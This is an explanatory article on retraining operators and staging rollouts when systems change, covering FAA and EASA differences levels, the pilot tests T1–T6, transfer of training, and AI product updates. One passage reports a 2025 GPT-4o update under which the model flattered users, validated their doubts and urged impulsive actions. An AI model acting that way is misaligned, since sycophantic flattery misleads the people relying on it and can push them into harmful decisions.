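# Retraining operators and staging the rollout when an AI system changes

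## What changes for the operator when a system is updated?

Operator retraining is the instruction, practice and testing that people get when a system they already know how to run has changed. It goes together with staged deployment, in which the maker gives a new version to a few users first and to the rest only if the early results are good. Aviation has worked out in some detail how much retraining each change to an aircraft requires. Ships, nuclear control rooms and hospitals have their own methods. The same question now applies to AI products, which their makers can change several times in two months.

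The trouble is much the same everywhere. People learn a system by working with it, someone changes it, and they go on acting on what they learned from the old version. The operator, meaning the person who runs or supervises the system and answers for the result, may be a pilot, a nurse, a control-room engineer or an office worker who signs off what an AI model has drafted. (Aviation regulators often give the word "operator" to the airline.)

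### Two kinds of change

In an invented example, a manufacturer issues two updates to a hospital ward's infusion pumps, which push a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The first update moves the start button from the left of the panel to the right. A nurse reaches for the button, sees that it has moved, and presses it in its new place. The second update changes the default dose unit from milligrams per hour to millilitres per hour but moves no buttons, and the pump displays the unit only on a settings page that nobody opens in ordinary use. The drug contains 5 milligrams per millilitre. The nurse types 5, as on every other shift, and the patient gets 25 milligrams an hour instead of 5.

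The moved button is an interface change, a change in what the operator sees or handles. The new unit is a behaviour change, a change in what the system does in a given situation. The nurse notices the moved button on first trying to use it. Nothing on the panel indicates that the unit has changed, so the nurse may first learn of it from its effect on the patient.

This distinction concerns how the operator finds out about a change, not how dangerous the change is. A moved button can do real damage if another button now sits where the hand goes by habit; psychologists call this kind of harm negative transfer. Operators also sometimes know that a system's behaviour has changed. In October 2015 a wireless update allowed properly equipped Tesla cars already on the road to steer, change lanes and manage their speed. Drivers knew their cars had these abilities but did not know the limits. According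 to MIT Technology Review's *Drivers Push Tesla's Autopilot Beyond Its Abilities* (2015), a number of them immediately went out in traffic to see how far the car could drive itself, and one admitted to ignoring warnings until the car swerved across the double yellow lines towards an oncoming vehicle.

### What the operator carries over from the old version

Both kinds of error stem from the operator's mental model, a working idea of what the system will do and where it fails. The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, reviewed the concept in 1987 in *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*. The review defines a mental model as an understanding of what the system contains, how it works and why it works that way. A person with such a model can "run" it mentally to predict what an action would do before taking it. Many users understand less than this. The review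 describes people who printed files by typing long strings of commands they had memorised but did not understand.

When an update changes the interface, operators notice because the steps they memorised are interrupted. When it changes the system's behaviour, the same steps still work but produce a different result. Operators who never had a mental model of the system have nothing to compare that result with. Those who had one are more likely to notice the difference, but they also have more to unlearn.

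ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* reports a field study of eight petrochemical panel operators, who run a plant from its control desk. The researchers began with the usual definition of a mental model, a person's understanding of how something works. They then expanded it to include how the thing fails, what workarounds people use, and what confuses them. The sample is small, but the additions matter for updates because a workaround applies to a particular fault in a particular version.

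*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes an experiment in which participants fought simulated battles alongside AI systems with deliberately planted failures. One AI would stop attacking and only walk towards the enemy whenever there was an enemy in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines. People who understood the flaw did better, partly because they knew when to switch the AI off and partly because they could use their own units to draw enemies out of the bad quadrant and keep the AI working. The experiment did not include an update, but if one had moved the flaw to the top right, the screen would have looked the same, the AI might have been no worse on average, and the best-informed players could have been luring enemies into the quadrant where the AI now failed.

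Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, put the idea in its barest form. They treat the operator's mental model of an AI adviser as a function,

*m* : *x* → {T, F},

which marks each input *x* as one where the person trusts the AI to be right (T) or does not (F). People build up this function over many interactions, and imperfectly. An update changes which inputs the AI gets right. It does nothing to *m*, which sits in the operator's head and stays as it was until experience or training corrects it. An AI that has improved overall can therefore fail on cases its user had good reason to stop checking.

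Experience probably corrects an operator's outdated mental model slowly, judging by studies of people learning a system for the first time. In the experiments behind *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people overestimated AI agents relative to themselves, expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others even after seeing evidence against it, and never formed a complete picture of its strengths and weaknesses. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) followed new owners of cars with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the vehicle ahead. After six months of use, they understood the system better than they had at first and better than drivers who had received only nominal training, but not as well as a thoroughly trained group. Neither study involved an update, so they don't show how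 quickly people revise a mental model they already hold, but they suggest that experience alone is a poor substitute for training.

Human-factors researchers knew long before AI products that an operator's incorrect model of a system can lead to disaster. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) gave the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania as its example.

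### Qualification on a version

A pilot needs a type rating to command a large or jet-powered aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025), describes this as a one-time, permanent endorsement on the pilot's certificate. But the US legal definition of "type" covers a make and basic model, including only modifications that don't change its handling or flight characteristics. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses almost the same definition in its *Certification Specifications and Guidance Material for Operational Suitability Data* (2021). The pilot is therefore qualified on an aircraft that behaves in a certain way. Regulators let one rating cover several variants, but they ask for extra training to move between them.

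Most occupations have no such document. A nurse's competence with a pump depends on the pump's software version, but the nurse's licence does not name that version. An update can therefore reduce the nurse's competence without any change to the licence.

Aviation distinguishes between training, checking and currency, which people often group together as being "qualified". Training is teaching and practice. The FAA defines a check as an assessment of knowledge and skill against a set standard that allows only limited training or practice during the assessment. Currency is the experience a person needs within a specified period to keep operating safely, and EASA's definition also includes recurrent training.

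A pilot can have the first two and lose the third. Under EASA's *FCL.700 Circumstances in which class or type ratings are required*, a pilot who has not flown a variant in the two years after differences training must train again or pass a proficiency check in that variant, with exceptions for some light aircraft. US airline rules, in eCFR's *Training Program*, have a separate category, requalification training, for crew who qualified but then missed a recurrent course or check.

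An update can invalidate an operator's training, test results or recent practice. If it changes the dose unit on a pump, a nurse who took the course last year, passed the test and has used the pump daily since is untrained and untested on the new unit, and the daily use has strengthened the habit of working in the old one.

### Three sizes of retraining

The base version is the one the operator knows, and the candidate is the new one. How much retraining the operator needs depends on how the two versions differ.

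Familiarisation is the most limited form of training. The operator learns about the difference through reading or instruction but does not practise it. EASA's guidance calls only for "the acquisition of additional knowledge".

Differences training teaches pilots how one version of an aircraft differs from the base version, and includes practice on a training device or the aircraft itself. The UK CAA's *AMC1 ORO.FC.125 Differences training and familiarisation training* calls for it when a pilot moves to another variant of an aeroplane, and also when an airline introduces a significant change of equipment or procedures on aircraft its crews already fly, which is effectively a system update.

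Transition training is a full course for operators whose new system differs too much from the old one for shorter training to be enough. Under US airline rules, it applies to crew who have served in the same capacity on another aeroplane of the same group (propeller or turbojet). A European type-rating course gives some idea of how much work this involves. For an aircraft with more than one pilot, the course includes a written examination of at least 100 questions, and the pilot must pass a skill test within six months of starting.

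The FAA grades differences more finely than this, in five levels from A to E. Under the US airline rules, differences training must include everything in the initial course for the type unless the FAA finds that particular subjects or manoeuvres are unnecessary. With most software, by contrast, users get no training unless somebody makes a case for it.

Drivers train themselves instead. Dikmen surveyed Tesla drivers and found that they looked for information online rather than in the owner's manual, and that most checked several sources when their car received a software update. This is familiarisation of a sort, and to the drivers' credit, but nobody tests what they conclude from it.

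### Staged deployment and rollback

Retraining prepares operators for the new version, and staged deployment limits the harm if the version or the retraining is bad. The maker or the organisation using the system introduces the new version in steps, and takes each step only if the results of the last one are good enough. A step can add users, as when a hospital installs new pump software in one ward before the others. It can also give the system more authority. An AI assistant might at first only draft replies to customers, later send them once a clerk approves, and later still send routine ones without approval. If a step goes badly, the maker can withdraw the new version and restore the old one (a rollback).

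Aviation stages the transition for pilots as well as for machines. When new equipment or procedures are introduced, a pilot who has already qualified may fly for a time under the supervision of a check airman, which the FAA calls supervised line flying.

Releasing an update in steps helps only if someone compares the people who have the new version with those who do not. In March and April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, shipped three changes that made its programming assistant, Claude Code, worse. Each change reached a different group of users on its own schedule. By the company's account, the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation, and the complaints were at first hard to tell from ordinary variation in feedback. It also says that neither its staff's own use nor its tests initially reproduced the problems. Anthropic does not describe this as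 a staged rollout that went wrong, and it may not have been one, but it shows that uneven exposure by itself can hide a fault instead of containing it.

### What can change in an AI product

None of the three Claude Code changes altered the model. A supplier can change several parts of an AI product separately, and users can see some of those parts much better than others.

| Part | Example of a change | What a user can normally see |
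|---|---|---|
| The model | The supplier retrains it or substitutes a successor | A version name, at best |
| Its instructions | New wording in the system prompt, the standing text the model receives before the user's own | Usually nothing |
| Its thresholds and default settings | A scan-reading tool raises an alert at 70% suspicion where it used to do so at 60% | The alerts; the cut-off only if a settings page displays it |
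| Its tools and permissions | An assistant can now search the web, or send an email without asking | Often a new button or a request for consent, though a supplier can widen access quietly |
| Its screen | A menu moves | The change itself |

Only the last row is purely an interface change. The others can all alter behaviour while the screen stays the same.

Anthropic's first change, on 4 March, lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how much the model works through a problem before answering, from high to medium. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that the company was responding to complaints that the screen seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. Internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality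 controls*, but users soon reported that the product felt less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

The second change does not fit neatly into any row of the table because it was in the software that manages what the model can see. On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the clearing repeat at every later turn, which, in the company's words, "made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The third change was a line added to the system prompt on 16 April, asking for less wordy answers. The company found that the line, in combination with other prompt changes, hurt the quality of the code, and removed it four days later. Checking the model's version would not have revealed any of the three changes. Researchers use the term "update opacity" for the general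 problem that users cannot readily tell how or why an updated AI system behaves differently.

Sometimes the model itself changes. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company changed the system prompt as a stopgap (Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the start of the rollback to 28 April. Within a week, a ChatGPT user could have met the old behaviour, the new one, a patched version of the new one and then the old one again, under the same product name.

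Users and their employers did not have to do anything for this to happen. ChatGPT is a hosted product, so the model runs on the supplier's computers, and the customer's device only sends text and displays the reply. When the supplier replaces the model or edits its instructions, the next request goes to the new version. A contract may require the supplier to give notice or keep an old version available, but the update works technically without either. The supplier has ordinary reasons to make such changes, such as speeding up responses or fixing a fault. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and conceded that a single default could not suit them all.

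An airline knows when a new aircraft will arrive and can train its crews before then. An organisation that relies on a hosted model has no such date unless the supplier announces one, so it loses the usual occasion for retraining its operators. OpenAI did not announce its April 2025 update in advance because it expected the update to be "fairly subtle".

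## How does aviation decide how much retraining a changed aircraft needs?

When a manufacturer changes an aircraft, a group of FAA staff called a Flight Standardization Board compares the new version with the old one and publishes the minimum retraining that US airline pilots need. The FAA explains the procedure in Advisory Circular 120-53C, which replaced a 2013 version in September 2025. The circular is guidance, so a manufacturer can propose another way to satisfy the underlying regulations. FAA inspectors still use the board's findings when they approve each airline's training programme.

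The applicant, usually the manufacturer, first chooses a base aircraft and lists how the changed aircraft, called the candidate, differs from it. Each difference gets one letter from A to E for training and another for checking, with A the least demanding. A difference gets no letter if it affects neither flight safety nor what a pilot needs to know or be able to do. Pilots who know the base aircraft then fly the candidate to test whether the letters are right.

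### Differences levels A to E

| Level | Training | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The pilot reads a bulletin, handout or manual revision | None at the time, though later routine checks should include the item | A radio panel in a different place |
| B | A lecture, video or computer tutorial | An oral or written exam, or a self-test in the tutorial | A new autopilot alert |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces a particular system | A test on such a device, covering particular systems or procedures | A different flight management system, the computer that handles navigation |
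| D | Practice on a device that simulates manoeuvres in real time | A partial proficiency check covering the differences | A speedbrake with variable positions |
| E | Practice in a full flight simulator of the two highest grades, or in the aircraft | A full proficiency check | Very different handling, or sometimes a head-up display |

Levels A and B cover differences that the pilot only needs to know about. Level C covers differences that require new skills, which the pilot can practise one system or task at a time. Level D is for skills that the pilot has to use together, such as managing a new speedbrake while flying an approach and running a checklist, and the FAA does not accept practising each skill separately as a substitute. Level E is for differences so large that the pilot must train in a very realistic simulator or the aircraft itself. An airline may always use a better training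 device than the level requires. It may also add simpler methods, but not as a replacement for the required training.

Level A needs the most care, because it lets an airline send out a notice and assume that pilots have understood it. The FAA's table of levels therefore limits Level A to changes with "No safety impact if information is not reviewed or is forgotten". Its example is a different vibration-damping engine mount. A pilot who never read the notice might wonder about extra vibration during descent but would have no reason to fly differently.

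The condition about forgetting may not apply to every Level A change. The table lists it with three others: the crew already understands the system from the base aircraft, procedures change little or not at all, and the difference is self-evident once someone points it out. The FAA does not specify there whether a change must meet all four. The main text of the circular describes two separate situations, and only the first mentions forgetting. The second covers differences that a pilot will notice and easily accommodate, such as the moved radio panel or a new exhaust-temperature limit marked on a placard. On that reading, an important limit could still be at Level A, since the pilot can read it off the placard.

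The infusion-pump update in the invented hospital example would not qualify for Level A under either reading, because the new dose unit was both dangerous to forget and not shown on the panel.

A supplementary appendix to ACT ARC's *Flight Standardization Board Training Differences & Device Levels Requirements* (2021), a recommendation from an FAA advisory committee on airline training, proposes removing the condition, though the committee did not include this in its formal recommendation. The appendix argues that how hard a fact is to learn is unrelated to how much harm a pilot could do by forgetting it. For example, a new limit in the flight manual may be important to safety, yet a pilot may remember it after reading it once.

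That is a fair point about teaching, but a pilot trained at Level A usually takes no test at the time either, and the more harm forgetting would do, the stronger the case for a test. The FAA sets the training and checking levels separately, so it could in principle pair Level A training with Level B checking. It kept the condition in 2025, whereas Europe dropped nearly the same wording in 2021. That wording appears in the older text reproduced in EASA's *Certification Specifications for Operational Suitability Data (OSD) Flight Crew Data (CS-FCD)*, a guide to the 2021 changes, but not in that year's consolidated rules.

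ACT ARC also complained that the boundaries between levels are not always clear. The FAA defined Levels A and B by how the pilot is taught, and C and D by the device the pilot trains on. A board therefore has to consider the training method or device before it can assign a difference to a level. The committee's appendix would define each level by what the pilot must acquire: basic knowledge for A, complex knowledge for B, independent skills for C, interrelated skills for D, and complex skills for E. Pilots can learn the Level E skills only where the task feels as it does in the aircraft. The 2025 circular still names its levels after methods and devices, although the conditions listed beside them also mention skills.

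### How pilots test the proposed levels

The applicant first proposes the letters. To test them, the board selects pilots who are trained, experienced and current on the base aircraft and have had no training on the candidate. It uses FAA employees and may add industry pilots whom the applicant nominates. For airliners with 30 or more passenger seats, and their cargo versions, the group includes pilots of varying experience from the US and foreign airlines that expect to fly the aircraft. The board also considers whether a pilot's technical background could prejudice the result.

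The FAA has six tests, T1 to T6, and uses only those that a case calls for.

T1 is for changes that the applicant believes need no more than Level A or B. Each pilot first takes a flight check in the base aircraft or its simulator, to show the board how well that pilot normally flies. The pilot then takes the relevant parts of a check in the candidate, with no training on it. If pilots who know only the base aircraft can fly the candidate to standard, they need little training beyond facts about it. If they pass, the board assigns Level A or B, and the candidate gets either the same type rating as the base aircraft or one in common with it. If they fail, the board can allow a retest, but the applicant generally has to go on to T2 and T3, and can ask for credit for the items the pilots passed. An applicant that expects to need more than Level B can skip T1.

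T2 compares how the two aircraft handle, again without training. The pilots fly selected normal and abnormal manoeuvres, first in the base aircraft and then in the candidate. The board assesses whether the pilots meet the standard and how much harder the manoeuvres are in the candidate. The applicant supplies a safety pilot, who can run checklists, make routine callouts and set up systems but can't help with anything related to handling. If the pilots pass, Level D is probably the highest level the candidate will need, and T3 follows. If they fail, either the aircraft handle very differently in a critical phase of flight, or many smaller differences together justify training in a full simulator or the aircraft itself. The candidate then gets Level E and its own type rating, but the applicant can still use the results to argue for a shorter course for pilots who know the base aircraft.

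In T3, pilots take the applicant's proposed differences course and then a check, so a bad result may be due to the course rather than the pilots. After the check, they fly as they would in ordinary airline service, with typical weather, routes, airports and air traffic control. The FAA adds these flights because a check samples a pilot's knowledge and skill only in "a limited and highly structured environment". A pilot on a check expects to be tested on the differences, but on an ordinary flight has to remember them unprompted while dealing with everything else. The FAA tells the flights' designers to consider how likely a failure is, what it could lead to, and how soon the pilot would discover and correct it. The flights can also include permitted equipment faults, and they let the board see which pilot errors the differences might cause.

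This stage seems to be the procedure's best safeguard against behaviour changes that pilots understand in a classroom but forget in the cockpit. It's odd, then, that the FAA is inconsistent about whether a board has to use it. The circular's definitions leave the line flights to the board's discretion, but its instructions for T3 require them before the board first assigns levels.

Passing T3 confirms the level, up to D, and the proposed training and checking. If the pilots fail because the course was poor, the applicant can revise the course and try again with different pilots. A failure generally can't lead to a lower level. After failing at Level C, an applicant can retest at C or D, and after failing at D, it can retest at D or E. Repeated failure at D can lead to Level E. The applicant can propose a lower level later if the aircraft, the technology or the training methods have changed.

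The T4 test is for applicants who want to loosen the board's currency requirements, which call for recent experience on particular systems and manoeuvres. An applicant may think these are stricter than necessary, perhaps because a simulator for the aircraft now exists. The FAA accepts the applicant's proposed requirements if the test shows that they are equally safe, and otherwise keeps the existing ones. The FAA does not prescribe what the pilots fly in T4 or how they train beforehand, because both depend on the proposal.

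T5 is for aircraft that need a full course, either because the applicant has claimed no similarity with an older type or because the candidate failed T2 or T3. An applicant can also use it to get credit for similarities in a transition course. The pilots take the proposed course, a full proficiency check and, where applicable, the same kind of realistic line flights as in T3. A pass validates the course at Level E. If they fail, the applicant has to improve the course, because there is no higher level.

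The T6 test checks whether take-offs and landings in one aircraft can count towards a pilot's recent experience in another. Pilots get refresher training on the base aircraft, then make at least three take-offs and landings in the candidate aircraft without the autopilot and without any training on it. The applicant must consider the effects of weight, centre of gravity and crosswinds when designing the test. If the pilots fail, take-offs and landings in one aircraft don't count towards recent experience in the other.

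So pilots fly T1, T2 and T6 without training on the candidate aircraft, which lets the board see what they do with the habits they already have. But these tests can only reveal differences that come up during the manoeuvres flown. If the candidate behaves differently only after a rare failure, and nobody includes that failure in the test, the pilots could fly well and the board would not learn about the difference.

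The results also determine the type rating. Two aircraft with the same type certificate (the FAA's approval of the design) share a type rating if their training differences are no higher than Level D. At those levels, two aircraft of the same make with different certificates get separate ratings, but the FAA can treat the ratings as common. Level E differences normally require a different rating, but equipment such as a head-up display, which projects flight information into the pilot's view of the outside world, may require Level E training without a new rating.

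### From single differences to one entry

The FAA illustrates the paperwork with two sample tables comparing two imaginary aircraft, YYY (the base) and ZZZ (the candidate). The first four rows below come from the table of design differences and the other five from the table of manoeuvre differences.

| Difference in ZZZ | Flight characteristics change? | Procedure changes? | Training | Checking |
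|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance bars for take-off or go-around start at 12° rather than 8° | No | No | A | A |
| New audio system | No | Yes | B | A |
| Pilots tune radios through a new management unit | No | Yes | C | A |
| Either of these units can display engine readings | No | Yes | C | C |
| Outside inspection includes a tailskid | No | Yes | A | A |
| Optional automatic throttle for take-off | No | Yes | C | C |
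| Flap setting 1 not certified for take-off | No | No | A | A |
| Optional autopilot saturation alert | No | Yes | B | B |
| Variable-position speedbrake | Yes | Yes | D | D |

The FAA then reduces all the rows to a single entry in a master table, which has one cell for each pair of aircraft. The entry consists of the highest training level and the highest checking level among the rows. If *t*₁ to *t*₉ are the training letters and *c*₁ to *c*₉ the checking letters,

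entry = max(*t*₁, …, *t*₉) / max(*c*₁, …, *c*₉).

The four design rows alone would give C/C. The speedbrake raises both letters to D, so the entry for a pilot going from YYY to ZZZ should be D/D, but the FAA's sample master table has C/B for the same pair. All the aircraft names and letters in these samples are bracketed placeholders, and nobody seems to have made them consistent.

C/B would be the right answer for a slightly different aircraft. Take away the speedbrake, the automatic throttle and the engine readings, and the highest training level left is C, for tuning the radios, while the highest checking level is B, for the autopilot alert. The two halves of an entry can come from different rows because the board sets training and checking independently. In the case of the radios, the pilot has to practise on a device but takes no test on it at the time. (The FAA elsewhere calls for a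 check on complex systems at Level B or above, so presumably it does not regard this one as complex.)

The highest-rated row sets the overall level, so the eight easier rows don't lower the level set by the speedbrake. Under the same rule, a hundred rows at Level B would still produce only a Level B, even if no pilot could keep a hundred new facts in mind. The FAA addresses this problem separately by asking the board to consider the number and size of the changes, which "either individually or in aggregate" may call for more than Level D.

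The entry also depends on the direction of the move. A pilot who loses an automatic function has to remember to do its job by hand, while a pilot who gains one has to learn to supervise it. In the sample master table, the entry is therefore C/B from YYY to ZZZ and B/C from ZZZ to YYY.

It is hard to see how the flap row meets the Level A condition. A pilot who forgets that takeoff with the first flap setting is no longer allowed would seem to affect safety, unless something else in the cockpit catches the mistake. The sample gives no reasoning, and one invented row is not evidence of how boards behave. The row does fit the advisory committee's point that some safety-critical limits are very easy to teach, and it suggests that the FAA's own staff may not always apply the condition strictly.

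### How each airline adapts the minimum

The master table applies to every airline, but airlines fly different mixes of variants and may have different equipment installed. Each airline that mixes variants therefore draws up its own tables, which the FAA calls operator differences requirements ("operator" here means the airline). It picks a base aircraft, typically the one its pilots qualified on first or the one it has most of. It then lists the differences within its fleet and explains how it will train and check pilots on each. An FAA inspector assigned to the airline approves the tables, which can be stricter than the master table but not looser.

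Footnotes to the master table allow some adjustment. A pilot who already knows a particular navigation computer from another aircraft may get credit for it, since that knowledge probably carries over. The board can also attach a restriction to a piece of equipment, or set different requirements for first-time and recurrent training.

When an airline modifies an aircraft it already flies, the inspector first decides whether the change affects the knowledge, skills or abilities that pilots need for safe flight. If it does, the airline must describe the difference, analyze its effects and propose training. The inspector can approve these only if the FAA's Air Transportation Division agrees. The division also informs the board, which can accept the inspector's analysis, ask for more information or order some or all of the tests.

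The FAA calls flying both the old and the new variant mixed-fleet flying. The airline can count some training, checks or recent flying in one aircraft towards the other, and every relevant entry in the master table applies to the pilot. Alternating between nearly identical cockpits carries its own risk of error, which researchers have studied in mixed-fleet pilots. T3's line flights are partly meant to detect this risk before airlines start mixed-fleet flying.

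A pilot who has completed the training and passed the check may still need a period of supervised line flying. The board can recommend this when the aircraft has a new system, when the airline begins a new kind of operation such as ocean crossings, or when the aircraft will fly in unusual conditions, such as among mountains. Pilots are then supervised where a difference is most likely to cause a mistake. The FAA leaves the recommendation to each board, and its circular sets no standard length for the supervision.

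### How the European rules differ

EASA's flight-crew data rules of September 2021 use the same five letters and six tests, but add a third letter to the rating, for currency. A difference rated C/B/D, for example, might require pilots to practise on a system device, take a short check, and keep flying certain manoeuvres.

Under Level A currency, recent flying in any variant counts for all variants under the same type rating. At Level B, the pilot must review the differences from time to time, for example after 90 days without flying the variant. The airline decides what the pilot should read, and a pilot's own class notes don't count unless the airline has verified them. Level C requires recent use of a particular system, typically within 90 days, and Level D requires recent practice of particular manoeuvres. At Level E, the pilot must meet the recent-experience rules in each aircraft separately.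 The FAA's board also sets currency recommendations, but its master table has no column for them. The European table does, which makes it harder to overlook that pilots may forget a difference within months of learning it.

The European rules are also more explicit about what manufacturers and airlines must each do. A manufacturer must supply an outline of the training course, but airlines may treat it as a recommendation. Airlines must follow the master table between variants, the difference tables for modifications, and what EASA calls training areas of special emphasis, which are items of knowledge or skill that pilots need to operate the aircraft safely. A manufacturer may identify such an area because pilots are likely to misunderstand a system, or because training is part of the protection against a serious failure. EASA expects these items to generally need at least Level B training,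 which may partly replace the condition about forgetting that EASA dropped from Level A.

The data rules refer to the pilot-licensing rule FCL.710 for the distinction between familiarisation and differences training. Only differences training includes practice, so Levels A and B seem to amount to familiarisation, and Levels C and D to differences training. EASA does not state this equivalence in the data rules, and it confuses the terms by describing even Level A as "differences training". What the pilot has to do is still clear enough from the level's letter.

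EASA expects that a new model or series will usually count as a new variant, and a large modification, such as a new set of cockpit electronics, may also count as one. For smaller changes, which don't create a new variant, the manufacturer only amends the difference tables that airlines work from.

### Where the method is weak

The applicant, which is the company that designed the aircraft, identifies the differences, proposes their levels and the tests, and suggests in advance how to interpret the results. The board has to agree to all of this. It can reject a proposal, order further tests or set stricter requirements, and it invites comments from airlines and pilots' associations before it publishes. This arrangement is understandable because the company knows the new aircraft best. But if the company omits a difference, that difference gets no level and no training unless somebody on the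 board notices.

Since revising its guidance in 2025, the FAA has asked airliner manufacturers to disclose any system that can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew, and how that system can fail. For airliners with 30 or more passenger seats, the manufacturer should also explain why it expects pilots to respond to a new kind of serious failure in the way and time that its safety assessment assumes. The revision responds in part to a law that Congress passed in 2020, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. These disclosures should help, but they still rely on the manufacturer to understand and describe its own system correctly.

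The choice of base aircraft can also hide a large change. Suppose a manufacturer produces ten versions and compares each only with the one before. Every step might be Level A or B, even though a pilot going straight from the first version to the tenth would need Level D. The FAA calls it "imperative" to choose a base aircraft that shows both the largest differences and the changes that have accumulated over the design's life, but it gives no rule for doing so.

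The tests may also involve few pilots, because the circular sets no minimum and the FAA and the applicant agree on the number case by case. If ten pilots flew a test and none made a certain mistake, as many as a quarter of all pilots could still be prone to it, at 95% confidence (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). When a pilot fails, the board has to judge whether the aircraft, the course or the pilot was at fault, and that judgement affects the result more when the group is small.

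The FAA prefers manufacturers to finish testing the aircraft's functions and reliability before the board begins its work, but it lets the two overlap. When they overlap, the board may have to work without the final flight manual, and may have to repeat tests if something important fails.

The FAA lets its staff decide a type rating by analysis, without a test pilot, if a change does not affect handling, does not significantly alter systems or procedures, and needs no more than Level A or B training. Examples include new weight limits, more passenger seats, conversion from passengers to cargo, some engine changes and minor upgrades to cockpit electronics. Europe allows much the same, and for Level A or B differences a manufacturer there may be able to complete tests T1, T2 and T3 without a flight.

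Analysis is sensible for extra seats, where a test flight would be unnecessary. Electronics are more difficult, because an upgrade can change when a warning sounds while leaving every display as it was, and the FAA does not define "minor". T1 and T2 are also meant to determine whether a change affects handling and whether pilots can manage with a bulletin, so whoever chooses analysis instead has to assume part of the answer. The FAA expects that in most cases "it should be obvious that the change will not affect aircraft handling". Where it isn't obvious, the board can ask the FAA's certification engineers for data or use the applicant's own flight tests.

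## Why can a small difference cause more errors than a large one?

A pilot who moves to a nearly identical cockpit can make more errors than one who moves to a completely unfamiliar cockpit. The old habits work almost everywhere, so the pilot keeps using them, including in the one place where they are now wrong. In an unfamiliar cockpit, the pilot knows the old habits are useless and looks for each control before touching it. The FAA's letters rise with the amount a pilot has to learn, which is sensible for planning a course, but a higher letter doesn't always mean more errors.

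### When old habits help and when they harm

Transfer is the effect of earlier learning on performance somewhere else. Pennings, Landman and Groen (2025), in *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions*, call it positive when the learning improves performance, negative when it worsens performance, and zero when it has no effect.

In 1949, the American psychologist Charles Osgood published the classic account of why similarity between two tasks sometimes helps people and sometimes confuses them. He separated the similarity of the situations from the similarity of the responses they call for, and plotted both against the amount of transfer. Arnould's *transfer and retroaction surface* describes the result as a three-dimensional graph. If the right response stays the same, transfer is positive and grows as the situations become more alike. If the right response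 changes, interference is worst when the situation looks exactly as it did before.

| Situation | Right response | Expected transfer | Example with the infusion pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks the same | Same | Strongly positive | A replacement pump with the same panel and dose unit |
| Looks different | Same | Weakly positive | A redesigned panel, on which the nurse still types 5 |
| Looks the same | Different | Negative, and worst if the new response is the opposite of the old | The same panel with a new unit, so that the nurse must type 1 instead of 5 |
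| Looks different | Different | Little either way | A pump on which the nurse picks the drug from a menu |

On this account, changing a pump's dose unit while leaving its panel the same is close to the worst case. A hospital that bought completely different pumps would have to train its nurses for longer, but they would probably read the screen before typing anything.

*The effects of meaningful similarity and practice in the transfer of training* explains that Osgood's theory also predicts less interference when the old and new responses are more alike. This prediction is hard to apply to machinery because it is hard to judge how alike two responses are. Typing 5 and typing 1 are nearly the same movement, but one delivers five times the dose of the other. Osgood's graph describes people learning one list of items after another, where similarity is easier to judge. Later psychologists also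 criticised the graph's treatment of negative transfer.

The claim that tasks are dangerous when they look alike but differ underneath has held up better than the details. Pennings and colleagues cite ten papers that connect such tasks with negative transfer, on subjects ranging from language learning to company acquisitions. One is Lyall and Wickens's 2005 work on pilots who fly two types of aircraft.

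The experimental evidence is thinner than that list suggests. Pennings and colleagues found only about a dozen recent studies of negative transfer, most of them done in laboratories and far removed from professional work. They repeat a complaint from 1989 that anecdotes about negative transfer are very common but convincing experiments are rare. In some of the experiments, the harm was also slight and people had time to overcome it with practice, as when they changed to a new text editor. That is reassuring for everyday tasks, but less so for an action that an operator performs once in five years, because everyday use gives no chance to unlearn the old way.

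Training can teach the wrong response. On 12 November 2001 an American Airlines Airbus A300 flew into another aircraft's wake shortly after leaving New York. The pilot used so much rudder in both directions that the rudder broke away, and the aircraft crashed. US investigators listed the design of the rudder system and parts of the airline's training programme as contributing factors. A simulator exercise had presented an unrealistic scenario and inhibited the flight controls. The investigators thought this could have taught pilots a technique that worked in the simulator but was dangerous in the air, though they did not conclude that it had. An organisation would take the same risk if it retrained people on a mock-up that had the new version's screen but behaved like the old version.

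### An average can hide a reversed action

Researchers often measure transfer by how much learning time it saves. They compare a control group, who have never used the old system, with a transfer group, who have. If *C* is the time the control group needs to reach a set standard on the new system and *T* is the time the transfer group needs, then

percent transfer = 100 × (*C* − *T*) / *C*.

Suppose newcomers need 20 hours to master a new pump and nurses who know the old one need 12. Transfer is 100 × (20 − 12) / 20 = 40%, the share of learning time that experience with the old pump saved. If newcomers learn to silence a particular alarm in 20 minutes but the experienced nurses need 25, transfer for that task is 100 × (20 − 25) / 20 = −25%, because experience with the old pump slowed them down.

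Both things can be true of the same update. Imagine a course of ten tasks, each of which takes a newcomer 10 minutes. Experienced nurses learn nine of them in 5 minutes each. The tenth is an emergency action that the update has reversed: turning a dial clockwise used to stop the flow and now opens it fully. The experienced nurses need 16 minutes before they reliably turn it the new way. In total,

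*C* = 10 × 10 = 100 minutes, and *T* = 9 × 5 + 16 = 61 minutes,

so transfer for the whole course is +39%. For the emergency action alone it is 100 × (10 − 16) / 10 = −60%.

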